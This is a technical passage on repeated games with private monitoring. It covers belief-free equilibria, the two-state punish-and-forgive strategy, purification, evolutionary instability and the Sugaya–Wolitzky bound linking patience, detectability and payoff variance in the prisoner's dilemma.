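Players whose δ is above the window can lower their effective discount factor. If they see a public random draw after each period, they can use it to decide whether to continue the current game or start again, with each player choosing afresh between grim trigger and permanent defection. Suppose δ is 0.9 and they want to behave as if it were 0.4. They continue with probability 0.4/0.9, or about 44%, and otherwise start again. A player's expected payoff after a restart doesn't depend on what they did before it, so only the chance of continuing affects the incentive to cheat. The effective discount factor is therefore 0.9 × 0.44, or about 0.4.

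The players can also aim for an effective δ just above g/(1 + g), where payoffs are highest. Bhaskar and Obara use this to prove that, with a public draw, players can come arbitrarily close to full cooperation at any δ above g/(1 + g) if errors are rare enough. The restarts have the same effect as the sunspot in the two-period game, because they shorten punishments that would otherwise last forever.

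Without a public draw, the players can split the relationship into separate threads, a device that Ellison introduced. With eight threads, they play the first in periods 1, 9, 17 and so on, and the second in periods 2, 10, 18. They treat each thread as a separate game, so a bad signal in one doesn't affect the others. Moves within a thread are eight periods apart, so its discount factor is δ⁸. At δ = 0.9 that is 0.43, inside the window for vanishing noise. Any number of threads from seven to ten works at this δ, and ten gives the highest payoff, about 0.91.

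Because the number of threads must be whole, no number works in the running example for δ between 0.5 and 0.577. At δ = 0.55, for instance, a single thread has a discount factor above the window, and splitting the game into two threads lowers it to 0.30, which is below the window. At higher values of δ some number of threads always works, but the discount factor within a thread may be well above 1/3, where payoffs are lower. Bhaskar and Obara therefore need δ close to 1 to approach full cooperation with this method.

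Like randomising under public signals, both methods work only if the players know the exact δ. If they choose their mixture for δ = 0.4, each starts with grim trigger 75% of the time. At δ = 0.45, a player is indifferent only if the other starts with grim trigger 61% of the time. A player facing the 75% mixture would therefore strictly prefer grim trigger and stop randomising, and Matsushima's problem would return. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that, with conditionally independent signals and full support, no plan that remains an equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ can produce any cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even if players may randomise.

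In their proof, they look at the first period in which players randomise or respond to past signals. Until then, the players' private histories are independent, so each player must be indifferent between the continuations in use. To remain indifferent across a range of discount factors, a player must also be indifferent based on today's payoffs alone. This is impossible in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a higher payoff today, but possible in the hawk–dove game, where the best action depends on what the other player does. For hawk–dove, Cavounidis and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which players are peaceful in odd periods and use their private signals to randomise in even ones. The same strategy remains an equilibrium at every δ above 0.8.

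### Testing strategies by computer

Private histories multiply so quickly that nobody can check one by one whether a strategy is the best choice after each of them. In *Beliefs and Private Monitoring*, Phelan and Skrzypacz (2012) developed a method of checking finite-state strategies, where a player is always in one of a few states, such as "reward" or "punish", and moves between them according to the latest action and signal. The partner's history matters only through the partner's current state. For each of the player's own states, a computer can find the range of beliefs the player might hold about the partner's state. Because payoffs are linear in beliefs, the strategy only needs to be checked at the extreme beliefs in each range.

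One test of tit-for-tat uses a partnership where each player sees a private outcome that usually matches a shared underlying result. The shared result is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.55 if one does and 0.3 if neither does. A good outcome pays 1, cooperating costs 0.4 and the discount factor is 0.9. At an error rate of 0.025, a player in the reward state believes there is a 92–97% chance that the partner is also in it, while a player in the punish state believes the chance is only 4–19%. Tit-for-tat is then an equilibrium. At an error rate of 0.04, the two ranges are wider and closer together, and tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium under any starting conditions.

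An equilibrium can also fail because the players are too certain of each other's starting state. If cooperating costs 0.357 instead of 0.4 and the error rate is 0.025, the equilibrium fails when both players are certain to start in the reward state. After a bad first outcome, each would think it 20.3% likely that the partner was still rewarding, which is slightly too likely for punishment to be worthwhile. A device that privately assigns each player a starting state, and occasionally assigns them different ones, lowers that probability to 18.5% and restores the equilibrium. The initial doubt plays the same role as the random start in Sekiguchi's construction.

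Phelan and Skrzypacz also studied price wars between two firms that usually share five customers. Each firm sees only its own sales, and starts a price war after selling to none or all five. With a discount factor of 0.95, a production cost of 1 per unit and customers who choose the cheaper firm 95% of the time, a one-period price war can sustain high prices even if the number of customers differs from five in up to 4% of periods. If production costs nothing, a one-period war is too mild to sustain high prices, even with public signals. A two-period war can work, but if customers choose the cheaper firm 90% of the time, it works only if the number of customers differs from five in fewer than four in ten million periods. The firms have to agree on which period of the war they are in, and after some rare histories a firm thinks its rival may already have returned to high prices.

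*Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Iwasaki, Joe and colleagues, 2012) used a different method, treating the partner's state as a hidden variable in a single player's decision problem. A standard solver finds the best reply to a given strategy, and the strategy is an equilibrium if it is a best reply to itself. The researchers checked all 5,832 strategies with at most three states in a prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 1 and δ = 0.9. When each player's signal usually showed the partner's true action, only eleven distinct strategies were equilibria over a reasonably wide range of error rates.

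The most efficient of these, for some error rates, was two-period mutual punishment. A player cooperates until a bad signal arrives, then defects until two bad signals come in a row, and then cooperates again. Returning to cooperation after two bad signals keeps the partners coordinated, because when both are punishing, both usually see bad signals and so return together. Tit-for-tat does badly under these conditions, because after one error the partners tend to take turns defecting. When signals are almost public, however, tit-for-tat is the most efficient equilibrium with at most three states, and mutual punishment fails.

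Whether two-period mutual punishment is an equilibrium depends on *p*, the probability that both signals are correct, and *q*, the probability that only one particular player's signal is wrong. When *q* is close to zero, it is an equilibrium for *p* of 0.82 or more. At *q* = 0.04, *p* must be between 0.86 and 0.91, and at higher *q* the strategy is not an equilibrium. Grim trigger is an equilibrium for a larger range of combinations of *p* and *q* overall, but it has a lower payoff. At *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.01, its normalised payoff is only 0.53.

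These pure-strategy equilibria are consistent with Matsushima's theorem because the errors are correlated. At *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.04, each signal is wrong 6% of the time and both are wrong 2% of the time. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong only 0.36% of the time.

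## Strategies that work whatever the partner has seen

Most of the strategies in the last section work only if each player keeps estimating what the partner has seen. Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Piccione (2002) found equilibria that don't require these estimates. Each player responds to signals so that the partner does equally well by cooperating and by defecting. A player who gets the same from both actions is willing to choose between them by any rule, including one that keeps the partner indifferent. Ely and Välimäki prove that sufficiently patient players with sufficiently accurate signals can sustain any feasible payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma that give each player more than the minimum the other can force on them. This holds even if the signals are private and independent.

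Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004) named these equilibria in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*. An equilibrium is belief-free if, after every pair of private histories, each player's continuation strategy is a best reply to the other's. Learning the partner's private history would therefore give a player no reason to change strategy. Permanent defection also meets this definition, so the important question is whether a belief-free equilibrium can support cooperation.

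### The two-state strategy

Each player is always in one of two states:

- In Good, the player cooperates. After a good signal the player stays in Good, and after a bad one moves to Bad with probability φ.
- In Bad, the player defects. After a bad signal the player stays in Bad, and after a good one returns to Good with probability ρ.

φ is the probability of punishing and ρ is the probability of forgiving. From here on, ρ no longer stands for the correlation between signals. Each player makes these random choices in private, so neither can be sure of the other's state.

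Let H be the payoff a player expects when the partner is in Good, and L the payoff when the partner is in Bad. The partner gets a bad signal with probability ε if the player cooperates and 1 − ε if the player defects. When the partner is in Good, cooperating and defecting must both be worth H:

H = (1 − δ) + δ[H − εφ(H − L)]

H = (1 − δ)(1 + g) + δ[H − (1 − ε)φ(H − L)].

When the partner is in Bad, both must be worth L:

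L = −(1 − δ)l + δ[L + (1 − ε)ρ(H − L)]

L = δ[L + ερ(H − L)].

Subtracting within each pair gives

(1 − δ)g = δ(1 − 2ε)φ(H − L) and (1 − δ)l = δ(1 − 2ε)ρ(H − L).

These are incentive constraints that hold with equality. The temptation to cheat a cooperating partner determines how often the partner must punish, and the cost of cooperating with a defecting partner determines how often the partner must forgive. Putting these back into the first and last value equations and dividing by 1 − δ leaves

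H = 1 − gε/(1 − 2ε) and L = lε/(1 − 2ε).

In the running example, where b = 3 and c = 1, an error rate of 0.1 gives H = 0.9375 and L = 0.0625. Good standing is worth less than 1 because false bad signals lead to punishment, and bad standing is worth more than 0 because false good signals lead to forgiveness. Neither value depends on δ. As Wolitzky shows for perfect monitoring, players can also reach any pair of payoffs between L and H by starting in Good or Bad at random.

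At δ = 0.75, φ and ρ both equal 0.238 in this example. Cooperating once lowers a player's raw payoff by 1. It also raises the probability that the partner cooperates next period by 0.8 × 0.238, or about 0.19, and this effect shrinks by 24% in each later period. The player gains 3 each time the partner cooperates, so the expected discounted gains total exactly 1, which offsets the loss. Against a partner who starts in Good, a player gets 0.9375 whether they defect forever or cooperate forever.

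Correlation between the signals makes no difference. It may tell a player more about the partner's state, but a player who is indifferent in both states has no use for this information.

### The threshold and the error ceiling

The minimum discount factor for this strategy comes from the fact that φ and ρ are probabilities. The gap H − L, multiplied by 1 − 2ε, is 1 − ε(2 + g + l), so

φ = (1 − δ)g / (δ[1 − ε(2 + g + l)])

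and ρ is the same with l in place of g at the front. Requiring each to be at most 1 gives two conditions:

δ ≥ g / [1 + g − ε(2 + g + l)] and δ ≥ l / [1 + l − ε(2 + g + l)].

The larger of g and l sets the threshold. *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2016) states the same condition in different notation. When ε = 0, the threshold is max{g/(1 + g), l/(1 + l)}, which is Wolitzky's result for perfect monitoring.

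If l is larger than g, the two-state strategy requires more patient players than grim trigger does, even without noise. Both actions have to be optimal in both of the partner's states, so a player must be willing to cooperate with a partner who is defecting, which grim trigger never requires. With g = 1/2 and l = 2, the minimum δ under perfect monitoring is 1/3 for grim trigger and 2/3 for the two-state strategy. An error rate of 0.1 raises the two-state threshold to 0.784.

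In the donation game, g and l are equal and both conditions reduce to

δ ≥ c / [b(1 − 2ε)].

This is the perfect-monitoring threshold c/b divided by how much an action shifts the chance of a good signal. In the running example with ε = 0.1, the minimum is 0.417. At that value φ and ρ are both 1, and the strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates after a good signal and defects after a bad one. More patient players both punish and forgive less often.

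There is also a limit on the error rate. As errors become more common, H falls and L rises, and the two meet when ε(2 + g + l) = 1. The construction therefore needs

ε < 1/(2 + g + l).

At or above this ceiling, it fails at every δ because good standing is worth no more than bad standing. In the donation game, the ceiling is (1 − c/b)/2, which is 1/3 in the running example, 0.45 when the benefit is ten times the cost, and 0.1 when the benefit is 1.25 times the cost.

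The table shows the running example, along with the threshold for tolerant grim trigger when both players see a public signal with the same error rate.

| Error rate ε | Minimum δ, two-state strategy | Minimum δ, tolerant grim trigger with a public signal | Payoff H | Payoff L | φ and ρ at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 0.01 | 0.340 | 0.339 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.057 |
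| 0.05 | 0.370 | 0.364 | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.065 |
| 0.1 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.938 | 0.063 | 0.079 |
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.139 |
| 0.3 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.556 |

Players who start in Good get a payoff of 1 − gε/(1 − 2ε), the same as under tolerant grim trigger with the public signal. Private signals raise the threshold only because a punished player's payoff can't be held down to 0. The mixture of grim trigger and permanent defection yielded at most 0.77 at ε = 0.1 and, unlike the two-state strategy, has an upper limit on δ.

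Cooperation declines over time, so the payoff of 0.938 doesn't mean that the players always cooperate 94% of the time. In the running example, each player's chance of cooperating starts at 1 and falls towards 1/2, closing a fraction 2φε of the remaining distance every period. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, it is about 93% after ten periods and 60% after a hundred. Players with a higher δ use a smaller φ, so their cooperation declines more slowly, but they also put more weight on later periods. The two effects cancel, so H doesn't depend on δ.

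Similar strategies appear in a separate literature on zero-determinant strategies, which Press and Dyson discovered in 2012. A player using one can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. Some of them, called Equalizers, fix the opponent's expected payoff whatever the opponent does, as the two-state strategy does. *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) derives thresholds on the discount factor δ and error rates for Equalizers and finds that they exist at higher error rates only if δ stays high.

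### Why the prisoner's dilemma is a special case

In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner can reward or punish a player whichever action that player takes. The player gets at least 1 from either action if the partner cooperates, and at most 0 if the partner defects. The partner can therefore move the player's payoff anywhere between 0 and 1 while leaving the player free to cooperate or defect.

Few other games have this property. Ely and colleagues show that in a belief-free equilibrium, the set of actions that are optimal for a player in a given period can't depend on past play. With nearly perfect signals, the best reward for a player is the highest payoff the partner can guarantee across all the actions in that set, and the worst punishment is the lowest payoff the partner can hold the player to. They use these two numbers to calculate which payoffs very patient players can sustain. They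 also show that players never need more than two states each if they can use a public random draw to coordinate on which actions are optimal in each period.

Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they split, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter 3. A hunter who must be willing to do either can be sure of no more than 3 from a partner who hunts stag, because that is what hunting hare would pay. The hunters can still earn 4 each in every period, since hunting stag together is already an equilibrium of the single meeting. But belief-free equilibria rule out many unequal divisions. If one hunter averages 2.1, a folk theorem would allow the other to average 3.5, while a belief-free equilibrium allows at most 3.05.

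Ely and colleagues give three more examples. In the battle of the sexes, where two people want to go out together but disagree about where, belief-free equilibria reach every efficient payoff, but the players could get all the same payoffs by alternating among equilibria of the single meeting. In a one-sided version of the prisoner's dilemma, belief-free equilibria reach some efficient payoffs but not the one with the largest total. In the last game, the only equilibrium of the single meeting gives each player 0.2. Alternating between two of the outcomes would give each player 0.5, but a belief-free equilibrium can't improve on 0.2, no matter how patient the players are or how accurate their signals.

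The method nevertheless applies beyond two fixed partners. Takahashi used it for strangers who meet a new partner every period. Matsushima combined it with long review phases so that very patient players could tolerate much noisier signals.

### Less patience and more noise

*Achieving Sustainable Cooperation in Generalized Prisoner's Dilemma with Observation Errors* (Shigenaka, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2016) argues that earlier belief-free constructions work only in ideal cases, with δ close to 1, errors close to 0, or both. How far this is true depends on the game. In the running example, the two-state strategy works with a 10% error rate and a δ of 0.417. But if the benefit is only 1.25 times the cost, even a 5% error rate requires a δ of 0.889.

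Shigenaka and colleagues add a third action to the prisoner's dilemma. It gives the player who takes it the same payoff as cooperating, but lowers the other player's payoff by α. In the fruit trade, a trader might ship good fruit in a crate infested with beetles. Nobody would gain from this in a single meeting. In the repeated game, each player cooperates, except that after seeing a signal of defection they use the harmful action for one period. Players are always willing to punish because doing so gives them the same payoff as cooperating.

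There are now three possible signals, and each of the two wrong ones appears with probability ε. Defecting raises the chance of the signal that triggers punishment from ε to 1 − 2ε, so the expected punishment deters defection if

α ≥ g / [δ(1 − 3ε)].

The condition sets no minimum discount factor if the harmful action can do enough damage. With g = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, α must be at least 1.43 at δ = 0.5 and 3.57 at δ = 0.2. With α at its minimum, the players' payoff is 1 − gε/(1 − 3ε), which is 0.929 in both cases. Shigenaka and colleagues prove that no belief-free equilibrium of this two-player game has a higher total payoff than the best one of this kind, except where permanent defection does better.

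Greater harm can replace patience, but it can't remove the losses from false alarms. When ε is between 1/(3 + g) and 1/3, the equilibrium still exists, but each player gets less than 0 and would be better off if both always defected. The players also need a punishment they can carry out without any extra loss to themselves. Shigenaka and colleagues leave punishments that do involve such a loss to future work.

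Iwasaki and colleagues (2016) keep the usual two actions but let a pair of firms compete in several markets at once. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the two-state strategy has the highest average payoff of any belief-free equilibrium. With several markets, the firms can do better by pooling their signals. Each firm starts by cooperating in every market. When it punishes, it defects in only some markets, and its chance of punishing is not proportional to the number of bad signals.

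In the running example, two markets are too few for pooling to help. With ε = 0.1, the pooled strategy requires a δ of at least 0.833. At that value it yields 0.9375 per market, the same as playing the two-state strategy separately in each, and at higher values of δ it yields less. It does better only when there are many markets. Iwasaki and colleagues describe the patience it requires as mild compared with general folk theorems, whose strategies require almost complete patience. With two markets, the pooled strategy fails at every δ and error rate if g is 1 or more.

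### Reacting to information known to be irrelevant

If both players start in Good and the signals are independent, a player who gets a bad signal in the first period knows the signal is false, yet still moves to Bad with probability φ. The player is willing to do this only because they are indifferent, and Matsushima's theorem excludes such behaviour by assumption.

Indifference is a weak basis for punishment. Wolitzky points out that if players' tastes vary slightly from day to day, an indifferent player might follow that day's taste rather than an old signal that no longer matters.

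When players meet only once, random tastes help to justify randomising. Pei (2023) explains this in *Lecture 14* with the battle of the sexes. In the mixed equilibrium, one player goes to their favourite venue with probability 2/3, but only because that makes the other player indifferent. It is hard to see why anyone would choose their own probabilities for that reason. In Harsanyi's 1973 answer, called purification, each player receives a small, random bonus for one action and is the only one who knows its size. A player then goes to their favourite venue if the bonus is large enough, and almost always has a strict preference. To the other player, this looks like randomising, and as the bonuses shrink, the frequencies approach those of the mixed equilibrium.

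Purification can fail when people meet over time and have limited memories. Pei describes an example from Bhaskar in which one person is born every period with an endowment and may give part of it to the person born just before. Everyone would be better off if each generation gave. If people can see all past gifts, grim trigger sustains giving. If each person sees only the last gift, there is still an equilibrium with giving, in which people give if their predecessor did and otherwise randomise so that giving and keeping were equally good for the predecessor.

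If everyone's payoffs also include small random shocks, a person's best choice depends on their own shock and on how their successor will react. The successor can't see what that person's predecessor did, so the predecessor's behaviour affects neither. People therefore give just as often to someone who was generous as to someone who wasn't, which removes the reason to be generous. Nobody gives anything in any equilibrium, however small the shocks are.

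The two-state strategy has a similarly short memory, because a player's chance of cooperating depends only on their own last action and signal. In *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008) studied strategies of this kind under perfect monitoring, with payoff shocks that are independent across players and periods. They found that for almost all shock distributions, the game with shocks has no equilibrium with one-period memory that is close to the original. In an earlier version, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2004) showed that a longer finite memory allows such an equilibrium only if both players cooperate with the same probability after every history. The two-state strategy violates this condition whenever one player is in Good and the other is in Bad.

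They reply that players with unlimited memories can purify any equilibrium in which both actions have positive probability after every history. What happened yesterday matters if it slightly changes how the partner will behave later, because even a small difference in the expected future can change which action is better for some of the possible shocks. But the players then have to keep track of ever longer histories, which removes much of the simplicity that made the two-state strategy attractive. The two-state strategy as written also never cooperates in Bad after a bad signal and never defects in Good after a good one, so it lies at the edge of the class that this result covers.

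Wolitzky calls the issue subtle and not fully understood under private monitoring. Pęski (2012), in *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games*, proves that under three assumptions players ignore the past and repeat equilibria of the single meeting, whatever the discount factor. The assumptions are payoff shocks, strategies that sort past histories into finitely many classes in each period, and a rich set of signals that Pęski calls connected. Connected monitoring has infinitely many signals, which cannot be split into two groups that lead to clearly different beliefs. Small changes in a player's beliefs can then cause only small changes in the chance of each action, because the shocks smooth out any jumps. But a strategy with finitely many classes can change only in jumps, so it can meet both requirements only by ignoring the past.

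Pęski shows that the result needs all three assumptions. Two of the most common models, monitoring with only two signals and conditionally independent monitoring, fall outside it because they aren't connected. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out cooperation in the fruit trade, but it does show that payoff shocks can seriously undermine cooperation when signals are finely graded and players respond to them coarsely.

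### Invasion by defectors

An equilibrium is sometimes understood as a convention in a large population whose members pair off to play the repeated game. Occasionally a few members try a different strategy, and people gradually copy whoever earns more. Heller (2017) examines in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* whether belief-free cooperation would survive such experiments.

In the running example with ε = 0.1, suppose that everyone uses the two-state strategy and starts in Good, and that a few people begin to defect in every period. A defector gets 0.9375 against a member of the majority, the same as majority members get against each other. Two defectors who meet each get 0. A member of the majority gets −0.3125 against a defector, because they cooperate before they start punishing and again after false good signals. Defectors therefore do as well as the majority does against the majority,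 and strictly better against defectors, so their share of the population grows. These payoffs are the same at every δ above the threshold, so greater patience does not stop defectors from spreading.

Heller proves that in any game, a belief-free equilibrium can be evolutionarily stable only if the players always play an equilibrium of the single meeting, whatever has happened before. An evolutionarily stable strategy does strictly better against any other best reply to it than that reply does against itself. Some reasonable conventions fail this test, so Heller also uses a much weaker one, which an equilibrium fails only if a series of invasions can lead from it to an evolutionarily stable strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, every belief-free equilibrium with any cooperation fails even the weaker test, and always defecting can invade most of the known ones in a single step. Bhaskar and Obara's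 equilibria, in which players track beliefs, also fail the weaker test.

The objection is strongest for conventions that spread by imitation. It applies less to two firms that have worked out an agreement, because they are not drawn at random from a population of experimenters, although they too would lose nothing by ignoring the agreement. However, Heller also cites a result by Sugaya and Takahashi that, in general, only belief-free equilibria are robust to small changes in the monitoring structure. Together, the two results suggest that permanent defection is the only outcome of the prisoner's dilemma that withstands both kinds of disturbance.

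Players whose signals are correlated have another option. *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2008) relaxes the definition of belief-free equilibrium so that players may need to estimate the partner's latest signal, but nothing earlier. In an example based on the prisoner's dilemma, this allows simple pure strategies with one-period memory that yield higher payoffs than any belief-free equilibrium. Each player strictly prefers the prescribed action after every history, so the equilibrium survives tiny payoff shocks. According to Heller, such strict equilibria can also be evolutionarily stable, provided the signals are sufficiently correlated. When Heller wrote, it was still an open question whether any strategy can make cooperation stable when signals are conditionally independent and the players can't communicate.

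### A different equilibrium at each discount factor

In the running example, for every δ at or above the threshold of 0.417, some φ and ρ make the two-state strategy an equilibrium. When ε = 0.1, both probabilities must equal 0.714(1 − δ)/δ, so they have to change whenever δ does.

Suppose that both players choose φ = ρ = 0.238, which is right for δ = 0.75, but their discount factor is actually 0.8. Cooperating once lowers a player's immediate raw payoff by 1 but gains 1.17 from the partner's later cooperation, so the best reply is always to cooperate, even after a bad signal. If δ is actually 0.7, the later gain is only 0.86, so the best reply is always to defect. Neither player will carry out the planned mixture of punishing and forgiving in either case.

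Under tolerant grim trigger, players who are unsure of δ can choose a larger φ than necessary to be safe. The two-state strategy allows no such margin because its incentives must balance exactly, and a harsher punishment upsets that balance as much as a milder one does.

Cavounidis and colleagues proved that when signals are independent, no strategy that works at every sufficiently high δ can sustain cooperation, so a cleverer strategy wouldn't help. Their proof uses the fact that a player who is indifferent between two ways of continuing over a range of discount factors must also be indifferent on today's payoffs alone. The difference in payoff between the two is a power series in δ, with one term for each period. If the series equals zero throughout a range, every term must be zero, including the first, which is the difference in today's payoffs. The same reasoning rules out cooperation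 by a strategy that has to work over even a narrow interval of discount factors.

With strict incentives, players only needed to know that δ was above the minimum discount factor. For belief-free cooperation, that threshold is where a family of equilibria begins, and the players have to agree on the one that fits their exact δ. Two players who know only that their δ is above 0.417, for example, know that cooperation is possible but can't choose a strategy from that alone.

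Whether people know δ that precisely depends on where it comes from. Subjects in an experiment are usually told the continuation probability, but business partners seldom know theirs. Cavounidis and colleagues note that people may have only a vague idea of how long a relationship will last or where interest rates will go. The members of a firm or a political party also differ in patience and may disagree about whether a plan is worth following.

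The theorem doesn't extend to signals in general, and Cavounidis and colleagues call conditional independence a special property. When errors are sufficiently correlated, players can have strict incentives, and a plan with strict incentives at one δ also works at nearby values if the margins are wide enough. Payoff shocks might also help by replacing exact indifference. Cavounidis and colleagues leave open which equilibria would survive if players faced such shocks and didn't know their exact discount factor.

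## Limits on patience and monitoring that bind every equilibrium

The minimum discount factors so far each belong to a particular strategy or class of strategies. If the two-state strategy fails at some error rate, a cleverer one might still work. To rule out cooperation altogether, one needs a condition that every equilibrium must meet. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove one for any repeated game with noisy signals, public or private:

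deviation gain ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ].

Deterring a tempting deviation requires patient players, signals that respond to the deviation, and payoffs that vary enough to reward and punish. More of one can make up for less of another. But if the product of the three is too small, players in every Nash equilibrium behave roughly as they would if they met only once.

### What the bound measures

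All three quantities other than patience are averages over the whole course of play, weighted by the occupation measure, which is the discounted share of periods in which players take each combination of actions. If two players cooperate for ten periods and then defect forever, mutual cooperation has a share of 65% at δ = 0.9 but less than 10% at δ = 0.99. The payoff variance is the variance of a player's one-period payoff when the actions occur with these shares. The deviation is a standing rule, such as "defect whenever you are supposed to cooperate", and its gain is the average one-period profit from following it.

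Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. If y is a combination of signals, a the prescribed actions and a′ the actions after the deviation, it is

χ² = Σ p(y|a) × [(p(y|a) − p(y|a′))/p(y|a)]²,

where the sum runs over all y. The term in square brackets is the drop in a signal's probability as a fraction of its usual probability. These fractions always average zero, so χ² is their variance. Statisticians call it the χ²-divergence.

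Suppose a signal about a player's action is wrong with probability ε = 0.1. If the player defects instead of cooperating, the probability of a good signal falls from 0.9 to 0.1, or by 89%, and that of a bad signal rises from 0.1 to 0.9, or by 800%. Squaring these changes and averaging them with the probabilities under cooperation as weights gives χ² = 0.9 × 0.79 + 0.1 × 64 = 7.11. For any error rate ε, χ² = (1 − 2ε)²/[ε(1 − ε)]. It grows without limit as ε approaches zero, and it falls to 0.17 at ε = 0.4 and to zero at ε = 1/2.

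The formula counts all the players' signals together, even if each player sees only one of them. To justify this, Sugaya and Wolitzky imagine a "blind" version of the game in which players see only their own actions. A neutral mediator receives all the signals, but not the actions, and privately tells each player what to do in every period. Any equilibrium of the original game has a counterpart in the blind game, because the mediator can recommend whatever the players' strategies would have prescribed. The players also know less, so they have fewer ways to deviate profitably. A limit on cooperation in the blind game therefore applies to the original game and to any other game that differs only in who sees which signals.

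The bound thus depends on how much information exists, and does not reflect how hard it is for players to act on that information when it is scattered among them. Awaya and Krishna's bound depends only on the signals that the other players receive, so it can be tighter when a player's action mainly affects that player's own signal.

### The proof in three steps

The first step uses the incentive constraint in a single period. Let W be the player's expected continuation payoff, which depends on the signals. A player who deviates once and then carries on as if nothing had happened loses, on average,

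Σ p(y|a) × [(p(y|a) − p(y|a′))/p(y|a)] × [W(y) − average W].

This is a covariance, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. In equilibrium the loss must be at least (1 − δ)/δ times the gain from deviating, so

variance of W ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ]² × gain²/χ².

Each period's signals must therefore change the player's continuation payoff by some minimum amount. With g = 1, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, deterring a defection requires a continuation payoff at least 0.139 higher after a good signal than after a bad one. The bad signal has probability 0.1, so at this gap W has a standard deviation of 0.042, the minimum in the inequality. At ε = 0.4 the minimum is 0.272, more than six times as large.

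The second step follows this variance from one period to the next. By the law of total variance, the variance of W equals the variance of what one could have predicted a period earlier plus the average variance due to the latest signals. The first part comes from uncertainty that the players have carried forward. They can reduce it only by letting today's payoffs vary. Writing u for the player's expected payoff in period t, given what has happened before, Sugaya and Wolitzky obtain

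Var(Wₜ₊₁) ≥ Var(Wₜ)/δ − [(1 − δ)/δ] × Var(uₜ) + [(1 − δ)/δ]² × gainₜ²/χₜ².

Nothing has happened before the first period, so the variance starts at zero. Payoffs are bounded, so it can't keep growing at the rate 1/δ. Applying the inequality over and over shows that the variance created by incentives must eventually appear in actual payoffs. Taking discounted averages over all periods gives

average Var(uₜ) ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ] × average of gainₜ²/χₜ².

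The third step replaces these period-by-period quantities with the ones in the theorem. The ratio gain²/χ² is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least the square of the average gain divided by the average detectability. On the left, pooling all periods into the occupation measure can only raise the variance, because it adds the differences between periods. The result is

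payoff variance ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ] × gain²/χ²,

which rearranges to the theorem.

### Why the bound grows with the square root of patience

In the theorem, the largest deterrable gain grows only in proportion to (1 − δ)^(−1/2). Earlier bounds grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), roughly in line with the weight of all future periods relative to today, which is δ/(1 − δ). They grew faster because they considered one history at a time. At a single history, the players could let their whole future depend on the next signal, but they can't do this in every period, because the same future would have to depend entirely on each of many signals.

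In his lectures, Wolitzky explains the exponent with a review strategy, in which players collect signals for a number of periods and then decide whether to reward or punish. The longest useful review lasts about 1/(1 − δ) periods, or 100 at δ = 0.99, because players discount anything later too heavily. If signals are right 60% of the time, the number of good signals in 100 periods has a standard deviation of about 5. Even with the best pass mark, the chance that a given signal decides the outcome is only about 8%.

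At δ = 0.9999, the players can review 10,000 periods at a time. The standard deviation rises to 49, and the chance that one signal is decisive falls to about 0.8%. The gain from one defection is a hundred times smaller relative to the rewards at stake, but the chance that the defection affects those rewards is also ten times smaller, so incentives improve only tenfold, the square root of a hundred.

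The exponent matters most when signals are poor. Because of the square root, the bound depends on the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ. If detectability is much smaller than 1 − δ, every equilibrium is close to one in which the players ignore the future. A bound proportional to 1/(1 − δ) would imply this only if detectability were much smaller than (1 − δ)².

### The bound in a prisoner's dilemma

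Sugaya and Wolitzky work out the prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 1, where each player's action produces its own independent signal, which is right with probability π = 1 − ε. The relevant deviation is to defect all the time. It gains 1 in each period in which the player was supposed to cooperate and changes nothing in the others. If the player cooperates in a share f of periods, the average gain is f and the average detectability is f × χ². Squaring the theorem's inequality and cancelling one f leaves

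f ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × χ² × payoff variance.

Now let m be the share of periods in which both cooperate. If m were 1, payoffs would never vary and nothing would deter a defection. More generally, at least one player's payoff variance is no greater than (5/2)(1 − m). That player cooperates at least as often as both do together, so m ≤ K(1 − m), where

K = (5/2) × [δ/(1 − δ)] × (2π − 1)²/[π(1 − π)].

Solving for m gives m ≤ K/(1 + K). Sugaya and Wolitzky state a stronger cap, 1 − 1/K, which does not follow from their inequality. The difference is small when K is large. The next table uses K/(1 + K).

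| Error rate ε | Detectability χ² | Lowest δ the bound allows for 90% mutual cooperation | Lowest δ the bound allows for 99% mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.0 | 0.036 | 0.290 |
| 0.05 | 17.1 | 0.174 | 0.699 |
| 0.1 | 7.11 | 0.336 | 0.848 |
| 0.2 | 2.25 | 0.615 | 0.946 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.825 | 0.981 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.956 | 0.996 |

If signals are right only 60% of the time, 90% mutual cooperation requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.956, regardless of which strategies the players use or who sees the signals. The two-state strategy doesn't work at this 40% error rate, because the maximum for that strategy in this game is 25%.

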